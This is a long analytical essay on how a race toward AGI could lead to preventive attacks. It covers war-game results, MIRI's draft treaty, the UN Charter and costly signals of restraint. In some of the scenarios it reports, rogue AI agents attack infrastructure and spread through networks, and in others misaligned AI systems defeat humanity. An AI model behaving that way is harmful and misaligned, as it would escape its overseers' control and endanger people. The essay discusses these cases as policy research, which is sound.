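Their account has obvious weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and recalled what had happened. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Their growing worry might come from what the players did or from their own years of working on a game about catastrophe.

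In early 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that who held power in the United States was one of the biggest variables in the game (*Seeing the future of AI*). In the earlier games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and disrupted agreements with other countries. But even American players found it hard to switch between playing Democratic and Republican presidents, so this result may partly reflect the players' views of Republicans.

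### Whom the players blamed

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people usually play the president's senior security advisers. They spend two hours discussing a crisis and recommending a response. In October 2025, Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, described their aim as "not prediction but preparedness" and wrote that his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

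RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025. In it, a cyberattack takes control of vehicles, drones and robots, disrupts water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems.

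*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' responses depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to quickly prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Players also leaned towards more aggressive responses when they were unsure whether further attacks were coming.

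If intelligence agencies put the chance that China was responsible at 50%, a rogue AI at 30% and terrorists at 20%, any response the president aimed at one suspect would have at least an even chance of being wrong. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

This finding counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't depend on attribution. A government that loses a training run has to decide how to respond, and in these exercises the players' response depended on whom they blamed. The exercises may exaggerate the problem, because an attack that kills 26 people puts more pressure on a government to respond than a failed training run does.

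Nobody in the Robot Insurgency exercises played China. RAND also wrote the second turn in advance, so the players' first response couldn't make the crisis better or worse. The exercises are therefore evidence about what American advisers might recommend, but not about whether a war would follow.

### Force or a deal

Another of RAND's scenarios, Two Moonshots, gave players a choice between confronting China and seeking an understanding with it. Players first received intelligence that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Over six runs, players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to hold back China's programme or speed up the American one. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange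 for an understanding with China.

Predd and colleagues add that the more aggressive responses would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. That is worrying because those procedures give officials a chance to question bad intelligence. The players had trouble judging whether the Chinese timetable or the American company's claim was realistic.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, runs tabletop exercises in which someone plays the AI systems, whose goals may differ from those of their makers. A participant in two sessions reported that in one, the humans won easily after an American president who took the danger seriously led an international pause in AI development. China was happy to accept a deal that gave it a share of the future, since it would otherwise probably have lost the race.

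In the other session, it was China's government that took the danger seriously, and it was just as competent. It couldn't get a pause because the United States had more computing power and China had nothing to offer that a determined leader wanted. Countries with close economic ties to China, such as Brazil, were afraid to support its proposal, and the AI systems won easily.

At one point in that session, conventional missile strikes destroyed much of the world's AI computing power, which made Taiwan even more important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add three a month. If strikes destroy 70 units, a month's production rises from 3% of the world's computing power to 10% of what remains. An attack on data centres could therefore make a later fight over chip plants more likely.

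Two sessions are very little evidence, and this session began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. Still, the result is consistent with Intelligence Rising, where talks in the final stage usually failed to produce terms both governments could accept.

Only a few games of Intelligence Rising produced an agreement to slow the race or to develop transformative AI jointly, and in those games at least one party usually cheated. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Even if each of four teams has an independent 80% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 41%.

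The games that went best usually involved early cooperation between the two governments, and sometimes a pause before AGI. But when a team was ready to deploy transformative AI, the facilitator almost always offered it the option of waiting until the AI was safer. No team took that option, even though many of the players were worried about AI safety. The rules probably contributed to this, since a team could win by deploying.

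### How far to trust the results

Players in a war game don't lose their jobs, cities or lives if a decision goes badly, which probably makes them more willing to attack than a real leader would be. A team that is about to lose can also attack on the last turn without having to live with the consequences. In Intelligence Rising, attacks and broken agreements were common late in the game. Transformative AI was close by then, but players also had the least to fear from retaliation, so either could explain the behavior.

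The designers also decide how powerful AI is in the game. If whoever builds safe AGI first wins, everyone else has a strong reason to stop the leader. If the rules allowed a country with nuclear weapons to stay secure without AGI, as Fearon expects, the same players might see little point in attacking. Setting these rules is much like choosing the payoffs in a formal model, but players caught up in the story may not notice that the designers made this choice.

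Intelligence Rising's designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to make players think about rapid change. They later found that the game's pace had been closer to reality than their own forecasts.

The choice of roles also affects what a game can show. Like most of the formal models, RAND's Breakwater, a game from April 2026, has two players who act as rival AI powers. In Intelligence Rising, American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, a danger that could not arise in a game without separate roles for companies.

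The mix of players varied widely. In one run of Robot Insurgency, all 11 players were current or former American officials, and in another only one of the 12 was. Attribution was central in every run, so its importance doesn't seem to depend on who played. Intelligence Rising drew on a narrower group. In at least 25 of its 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. None of the games took place in China, and many of the players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

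*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that wasn't about AI. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An exercise with only American advisers can't produce that misunderstanding, and a game in which Europeans play China might produce it less often than a real crisis would.

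Some findings recur despite these differences. In both Intelligence Rising and Two Moonshots, players became more aggressive when they expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage. Two Moonshots provides better evidence of this, because its players could argue about whether the advantage was real, and those who believed in it chose differently from those who didn't. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercises both suggest that a deal is hard to reach once transformative AI is close. Taiwan also became important in both, because its factories make so many of the chips AI needs.

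The scenario exercise that CNAS recommends to Washington could test these findings properly if it had a separate team of people who know China's leadership well and let the two sides' choices affect each other. The organisers could then run the same crisis several times, changing only how much power AGI gives its owner, and count how often the players attack.

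## Bans on advanced AI and their enforcement by force

Players in the war games reached few agreements, and somebody usually cheated on those they did reach. Some supporters of a worldwide ban on superintelligence would, as a last resort, destroy the data centres of countries that cheated on the ban or never signed it. Unlike supporters of MAIM, they want governments to agree on a rule first, and they think force is less dangerous when it upholds a known rule than when one government acts on its own judgement.

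### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal of this kind in TIME magazine in March 2023. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like current conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would close the largest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved.

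Yudkowsky proposed that countries first agree to ban advanced AI development and use force only as a last resort. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a computing cluster, he wrote, the members should fear war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant this to apply even to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate.

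Some readers thought Eliezer Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is closer to what he wrote, which was that governments should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. In a note two days after his article appeared, he explained that he meant accepting some risk that the other side would use nuclear weapons. He supported the taboo against using them first.

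Other critics understood the proposal but still objected. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article pointed out that Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed anything. He conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and called his idea extraordinary, but cited Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. Another commenter replied that governments had sometimes used force against nuclear programmes but had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they thought had a reactor, and expected such a treaty to be incendiary.

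Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argued that attacks by individuals would achieve nothing, because other people and companies would carry on the work. He thought force could succeed only if it worked like a good law, "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". As an example, he imagined that North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He said diplomats should tell North Korea that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the site with conventional weapons if North Korea didn't close it. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would take the risk.

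How much risk of nuclear war is worth taking to stop a project depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Suppose that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping a project, that a disaster would kill all eight billion people and that a nuclear war would kill five billion. If the project were certain to end in disaster, the strike would save four billion lives on average, so it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of it causing a nuclear war was below 80%. If the chance of disaster were 10%, the chance of nuclear war would have to be below 8%, and if it were 1%, below 0.8%. Someone who also counts future generations would accept more risk. Two governments that estimate the danger differently could therefore sign the same ban and disagree about when to enforce it.

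### MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, accepts that signatories may have to use military force against a state determined to press ahead. The website also offers a draft treaty. MIRI researchers then produced a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they estimate that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

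The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it also bans further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them at a monitored site.

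Sixteen chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But developers have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continues for three more years, the same chips could do the equivalent of those two years of training in less than a month. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better training methods and chips, and to let officials revise the limits.

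A government that suspected a breach would first raise it with the suspected country and the agreement's executive council. That country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, governments would have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking Protective Actions.

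Under the draft, an attack must also be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publicly explain what it is hitting, why, and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. A country can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and others may still attack it if it works on superintelligence.

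Enforcement is only partly collective, because any single party with "credible evidence" may attack without asking the council. An inspection needs the council's consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under these rules, the United States might find it easier to bomb a Chinese data centre than to inspect one. In *Article III* of the earlier draft on the book's website, a conference of all the parties sets policy and elects the council. A council of two could decide faster when its members agreed, but smaller countries would have less reason to trust its decisions.

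### Collective off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal aimed mainly at European governments, adds a step between sanctions and missile strikes. It would create an international organisation to gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites and develop safe AI there, pausing when necessary. A country that broke the rules would lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power. Member states could also switch off chips remotely if perhaps 30% of them voted for it. If all this failed, or if someone seized control of the organisation, a single state could fire missiles at the sites, which would be far from cities.

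A mistaken shutdown would do much less harm than a mistaken air strike, and nobody would confuse it with the start of an invasion. The low threshold of 12 countries out of 40 would stop a great power and its allies from protecting a dangerous project, but it would also let 12 countries threaten the computing that the other 28 relied on. A country planning to break the rules would presumably try to disable the switches on its own chips first, and the others would then have to rely on missiles again to stop it.

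Reaching this arrangement looks more dangerous than the arrangement itself. France, Britain and other European countries would announce in advance that they might act against AI projects beyond certain thresholds, including American ones, to push other governments into joining. Force would then be a way to obtain an agreement, before any rule had been agreed. The thresholds would also be deliberately vague, so that crossing one would not automatically require an attack, whereas Yudkowsky wants warnings to be as plain as possible. The strategy's author is unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

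### Whether an agreed rule makes force safer

A known limit makes it easier for governments to avoid an attack. MAIM's proposed line is AI research done entirely by AI, and it is hard to tell when a project has crossed it. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an engineer can calculate before a training run whether it will exceed the limit. A company that stays below the limit has little reason to fear a strike, and its government has less reason to hide its data centres or put forces on alert.

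Yudkowsky adds that unclear warnings have started wars. On one view, Hitler misread Britain's polite messages about Poland in 1939, and Saddam Hussein misjudged how the world would respond to his invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Clear warnings can also fail. In November 1990 the Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait and authorised force if it didn't. Iraq stayed, and the war began two days after the deadline. But the war didn't draw in another great power. The Soviet Union had voted for the resolution, and China had abstained. An agreed rule may therefore do more to keep a war from spreading than to prevent it.

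Shared evidence could also prevent mistakes. In the earlier example, an intelligence service had a 10% rate of false alarms, and about a third of its alarms were real. If two such services had to raise the alarm independently before anyone acted, about four in five alarms would be real, but the services would miss 19% of real projects instead of 10%. The MIRI draft provides for pooled intelligence but doesn't require independent confirmation before an attack. It also lets governments skip the earlier steps in an emergency, and a government that expected a breakthrough within days would probably treat most suspicions as emergencies.

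Evidence that both sides accept may be getting harder to obtain. Scher and colleagues wrote their limits when everyday use of AI models did not clearly speed up work on superintelligence. They warned that a later agreement would also have to control how people run models, which would need more intrusive checks. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that an agreement would now need those controls. A government could accuse a rival of using permitted chips and an existing model for forbidden research, and the rival could answer that it was serving customers.

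Countries outside the agreement would not have accepted the limit, and it would look to them like an order from the countries that already had the best AI. The draft gives them a reason to join, since only members could have large numbers of AI chips. If members controlled nearly all the chips, few outsiders could run a dangerous project, and attacks would rarely be necessary. But a determined outsider would have a strong reason to hide its project.

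States can also use a rule as an excuse for military action. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus, and each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore the order the treaty had set up. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by Greece, and it still has troops there. The MIRI draft forbids conquest and regime change more explicitly, but the council examines an attack only once it has begun. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for limited protective action. Three months after they published the draft, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and this time regime change was one of their stated aims.

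The advantages of an agreed rule depend on the parties sharing evidence, inspecting before they attack and stopping the attack once the project stops, none of which the draft requires. If they do these things, force under the rule is probably safer than force by one state's decision. If any party can decide for itself that the evidence is credible, the only remaining advantage is the other parties' promise not to retaliate.

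### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace.

Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and say that a state may defend itself only once an attack has begun. Others also accept an older test, which comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces burned in American territory in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that a state could act in self-defence only if the need was instant and overwhelming and left no time for deliberation. Governments still invoke this test when they claim to be acting against an imminent attack.

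Fear of a future AI doesn't meet either standard. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and even if the model later gave its owner the means to attack, the owner would still have to decide to use them. The Security Council, with American support, unanimously condemned Israel for the Osirak raid, so the precedent Yudkowsky cites shows that a state can carry out such a strike, but not that the strike is legal.

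The MIRI draft nevertheless bases its Protective Actions on Article 51, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. It lets a party act when another state "imminently intends" to work on superintelligence, whereas the usual test is whether an attack is imminent. The version on the book's website makes the same appeal to self-defence in *Article XII*, though *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its authors aren't well versed in international law.

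Some governments and lawyers have argued for a looser test of when a threat is imminent enough to justify force. The American national security strategy of 2002 argued that states should adapt the idea of imminence to modern weapons, and that a greater threat made waiting riskier. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a government facing attack by an armed group should be able to consider whether it would have another chance to stop it. Superintelligence fits this reasoning better than most dangers, because a state that waited until its rival had finished building it might never get another chance. But Bethlehem was writing about groups that were planning attacks, and a company training a model may not intend to harm anyone. A UN panel considered the broader case for preventive force in 2004 and concluded that governments should take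 distant threats to the Security Council. It feared that letting one state act alone against a possible future danger would let every state do so.

An AI that escaped its makers' control would be more like an accident than an attack. International law sometimes excuses a state that breaks a rule to prevent a grave and imminent disaster. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker outside British waters, to burn off the oil before it reached the coast. But most lawyers don't think this excuse covers an attack on another country's territory.

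A treaty could only partly resolve the legal problems with enforcing a ban by force. Its members might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, though lawyers dispute whether that consent would still be valid if a government withdrew it just before an attack. The treaty couldn't remove the rights of countries that never joined, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

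The Security Council offers a clearer legal route to using force. It has treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to peace, and it could do the same for superintelligence without waiting for an attack. If it then authorised a strike on a North Korean data centre, the strike would be legal. Authorisation needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Each of those five can therefore block the use of force against itself or a country it wants to protect.

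### A great power that breaks the ban

If China or the United States secretly trained a forbidden model, it could refuse to approve an inspection and veto any Security Council resolution. It would also have promised not to retaliate against a strike, but a government that had just broken the agreement's main promise would hardly keep that one. The other country would be left with the choices it has now: sabotage, a strike that might lead to nuclear war, or a race.

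Governments have usually avoided force when another state broke an arms treaty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of workers. The United States concluded that Russia was violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and withdrew from it in 2019. Neither case led to a military strike. A superintelligence project might alarm governments more, but that would depend on how many of them shared Yudkowsky's view of the danger.

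Yudkowsky considers a case in which Britain, the United States and China all fear extinction and Russia refuses to join their ban. He argues that they should tell Russia plainly that they will destroy a large computing cluster even if it threatens a nuclear response, because the worst outcome would be for Russia to expect them to back down when they wouldn't. This makes sense if the allies have already decided to attack. If they haven't, a public promise makes it harder for them to back down, since they would lose credibility with every other country the ban was supposed to deter. Russia could also publicly promise to retaliate, and then both sides would lose credibility by backing down.

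Scher and colleagues mention some ways to respond to a breach without bombing a great power's homeland, though the draft agreement includes none of them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. They could make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left the agreement. Each measure would make a breach easier to punish and less likely to lead to war. But both governments would have to accept foreign control over technology that their economies, and perhaps their armed forces, depended on.

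## How a leading state can make an attack less likely

Even without a treaty, the country that leads in AI can lower the risk that a rival will attack its projects. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, points out that an AI race leads to war only if a government acquires a motive to attack and then decides that attacking is a good idea. Mueller focuses on that decision, while most writers concentrate on the motive. He thinks a state can influence the decision by making attacks likely to fail, threatening retaliation, or making peace more attractive.

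China's leaders may never consider an attack. Mueller suggests that they might let the United States build AGI first, then copy the results and count on putting them to better use. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy work they hoped to exploit. But neither government can be sure that the other won't consider an attack.

### Making attacks likely to fail

A state can shoot down incoming missiles, hide or harden its most important sites, or keep spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. Hardening means reinforcing data centres with concrete, securing software better, and protecting researchers from assassination and bribery. These measures work even if the rival does not believe what the state says.

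The state has to pay for protective measures in advance, and they can slow its own progress. They may also achieve little until they cover nearly every weak point. Suppose an attacker could stop a project by disabling its power, cooling, network or staff, with a 50% chance of success in each case. If the owner cuts three of those chances to 10%, the attacker can still choose the fourth and succeed half the time. Mueller therefore wants experts to play the attacker and look for weaknesses, since the worst ones may not be obvious. In the United States, private companies own most of the likely targets, and they may refuse to sacrifice efficiency to guard against a danger they don't believe in.

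Good defences also do little to discourage attacks that take few resources. If stopping the leader's project is worth 40 to a rival and a hacking attempt has a 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth 2 on average, so the rival would try it if it had to spend only 1.

A buried data centre can't be used to attack anyone, and Mueller thinks most protective measures give a rival little reason to feel less safe. Supporters of MAIM disagree because they see heavy fortification as a sign that a project's owner is preparing to dominate others. They have a point about timing, since a rival that was counting on being able to stop the project later might attack before the protections were finished, while it still had the chance. Powell's finding that slow shifts in power are less dangerous than fast ones suggests adding protection gradually, starting with measures that companies would want anyway,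 such as backups and better cybersecurity.

Mueller's first approach also includes destroying the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. That would itself be a preventive or pre-emptive attack, and he warns that it could trigger a major war if it happened between the United States and China.

### Threatening retaliation

Threatening retaliation may look cheaper than building defences, because the United States already pays for armed forces that can punish an attacker. But a threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI industry might not be enough. A country that is losing the race might sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse, and the rival has to believe that it would carry out the threat.

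A rival would probably believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for a bombing campaign large enough to cripple American AI, since even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. Mueller thinks that China's smaller arsenal protects its AI projects in much the same way. But a nuclear response isn't believable below some level of damage, and nobody knows in advance where that level is. A government can make smaller threats more convincing by committing itself in public, or by placing data centres near cities so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. Placing them near cities puts civilians at risk and is the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. An exact red line can also help, but the rival then knows how far it can safely go.

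Threatening retaliation works poorly against hidden attacks, because the victim has to know whom to punish. If an attack is worth 20 to the rival and the victim is certain to identify it, a threatened loss of just over 20 is enough to deter it. If the chance of identification is 20%, the threatened loss has to be more than 100, and a larger threat is harder to believe. Attacks that are small enough to hide usually do less damage, which limits the problem. Mueller considers getting better at identifying attackers one of the few measures with no obvious drawback, since it strengthens deterrence without threatening anyone who doesn't attack.

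### Making peace more attractive

Defences and threats will not stop a government that thinks peace would be worse than a war it may lose. In 1941, many of Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war against the United States, but Japan attacked because they saw the alternative as strategic ruin. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel the same way.

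A leading state could make an attack less likely by offering its rival a better future. Mueller's examples include technology exchange between American and Chinese companies and more openness about the purpose of American projects. Even a joint project between the United States and its allies, without China, might help if Beijing thought the allies would restrain Washington.

These offers also have drawbacks. Shared technology can make the rival better at attacking, and openness can help it identify targets. Governments can also withdraw benefits, so Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. Reputations change slowly, and distrustful officials abroad will always find some action that confirms their suspicions. He therefore expects reassurance to work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

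### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest examine in detail how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would show restraint, meaning that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a government planning domination would make the same promise. Theorists of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that impose a cost on a government and so give rivals evidence of its intentions or change its incentives.

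A government ties its hands when it accepts a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word. For example, the US president could publicly vow to use advanced AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. The government could also have this principle written into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Breaking the promise would then damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. A country that dominated all others would also have less need of a good reputation abroad.

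A sunk cost is one that the government pays at once and never gets back, such as a large research programme to make AI models obey those specifications. Patell and Guest show that such spending does not prove that a government is sincere. Suppose the United States would lose 30 in a war, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 from domination. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the loss of 30 and later gain 100. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so China cannot tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

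Instalment costs, which a government pays over time whatever it does, fail as signals for the same reason. An example would be a permanent budget for checking that the government's AI systems still follow the specifications. This spending is an even weaker signal because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

Reducible costs, which a government pays up front and recovers only if it keeps its word, are more promising. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it tried to dominate another state, the host could seize or destroy them. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a cash deposit would eventually have to go back to the United States, which would then be free to attack. An aggressive US government might try to take the chips by force, but it would have to act against the host and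 its main target at the same time.

### Future power and changing governments

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that affect all these signals. The first is an extreme form of the commitment problem, in which a cost that seems large today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. If a deposit is worth 2% of national income and AI then makes the economy ten times larger, the deposit falls to 0.2% of income, while the gains from domination may have grown. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or making it in things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

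The other difficulty is that a government's aims may change. A sincere president may lose the next election or become more ambitious as domination becomes achievable. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how a leader would use it.

Laws could make promises harder for a later president to break. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must tell Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Administrations have found ways around such limits. In 2011, Barack Obama's administration argued that air strikes on Libya didn't count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit didn't apply. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required presidents to consult Congress before any combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might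 be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Patell and Guest therefore want any new law to cover such attacks, and Congress to close the gaps that let presidents hide covert operations from most of its members.

Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for weapons invented by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were about to appear. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

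### Removing the option

A government could avoid the problem of changing aims by making domination impossible, even for its successors. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. The United States could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for domination, no matter who gives the order.

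Developers cannot guarantee either kind of system today. Users regularly get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and an AI's general research ability could lead to new weapons even if the AI never designed one directly. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same limits. Developers who fixed an AI's aims that firmly might be unable to correct a mistake in them.

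China would need to know that the American systems it had heard of were safe and that there were no others. The second is much harder to show, because ruling out secret data centres could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

Locks on weapons may be more practical. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after the other side has attacked. It would have to detect attacks correctly, even though the owner would have reason to fake one to unlock it and the enemy would have reason to disguise one to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace only has to determine its location. But either kind of lock would reassure a rival only if it covered most of the arsenal and the owner couldn't secretly remove it or build unlocked replacements.

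Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishment, such as cutting the power to important military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. They compare it with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A false alarm could leave the United States defenceless, and a way to override the power cut would weaken the promise not to strike first. They accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to any of these more speculative arrangements today.

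### When a partly believed promise is enough

A rival doesn't need complete confidence in order to hold back. One of Patell and Guest's formal models shows how much doubt it can tolerate. Suppose the present American government is restrained, but there is a chance *p* that the government in power when the decisive advantage arrives will be aggressive. Let *c* be the cost of a preventive war to the rival and *V* its loss if the United States dominates it. Waiting costs the rival *p* × *V* on average, and attacking costs *c*, so it waits only if

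*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

Suppose a rival would lose 30 units from a war and 100 from being dominated. It will then attack if the chance of an aggressive government in the leading state is above 30%. Suppose also that the leading state will hold two elections before it gains the advantage, and that each has an independent 20% chance of bringing in an aggressive government that stays in power. The total chance is 36%, so the rival attacks even though it believes the present government is sincere.

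The model assumes that the penalty for breaking a promise is too small to restrain the aggressive government. If the penalty were large enough to restrain any government, a change of government wouldn't matter.

It also assumes that the United States is certain to gain the advantage. If the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, the expected loss from waiting is halved, and the rival will tolerate up to a 60% chance of an aggressive government, so the two elections no longer lead to war. For this reason, Patell and Guest's main conclusion is that restraint is hard to make credible when rivals are sure of the threat and more feasible when they are uncertain. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise of restraint would only have to last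 until then.

Defences can make promises more effective. The model assumes that every preventive attack succeeds. If a hardened project would instead survive half of all attacks, the rival again tolerates up to a 60% chance, even if the United States is certain to gain the advantage. Reassurance is much less useful against sabotage when the rival would lose little by attempting it. If the rival would lose only 5 by attacking, the tolerable chance falls to 5% when success is certain.

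Rivals may not stay uncertain, because the visible signs of an intelligence explosion that worry Rendall and colleagues would remove much of their doubt. Many of the measures that could make an attack less likely would take years to negotiate or develop, so a leading state would have to start while its rivals still had doubts. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate in the meantime what AGI could do for its military power. The American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies make them to attract investors.

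### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States could make its promise official doctrine. Patell and Guest address a different fear by proposing that the leader promise not to exploit a finished system. Mazarr's promise could make theirs easier for a rival to accept, because a rival that can keep developing AI may expect any American lead to be temporary.

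Mazarr doesn't think there is enough trust for promises alone to work. The United States would also need good intelligence about foreign AI programmes and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of the strategy is resilience, which includes dispersing and defending data centres, and improving cybersecurity and disaster recovery across society. He compares this to the secure nuclear forces of the Cold War, because an attacker would know the victim could still retaliate. He also expects advanced AI to bring a series of smaller dangers, such as engineered diseases and systems that escape control, which bombing a rival's data centres wouldn't solve.

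Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War and emphasise resilience. Their AGI Rideout strategy adds a programme to develop countermeasures quickly when a rival gains new military abilities from AI. The strategy would not disturb American AI development, and it would keep as many options open as possible, whatever AGI turns out to be. Unlike Mazarr's strategy, it doesn't centre on a mutual pledge, so more of it could work even if China believed nothing the United States said.

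Both strategies reject reliance on preventive threats, which Mazarr considers unconvincing and destabilising. According to *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous review of *AGI Rideout*, Frelinger and Mueller fear that large attacks on AI infrastructure could cause catastrophic escalation. They also doubt that a government could tell when its rival was close to AGI.

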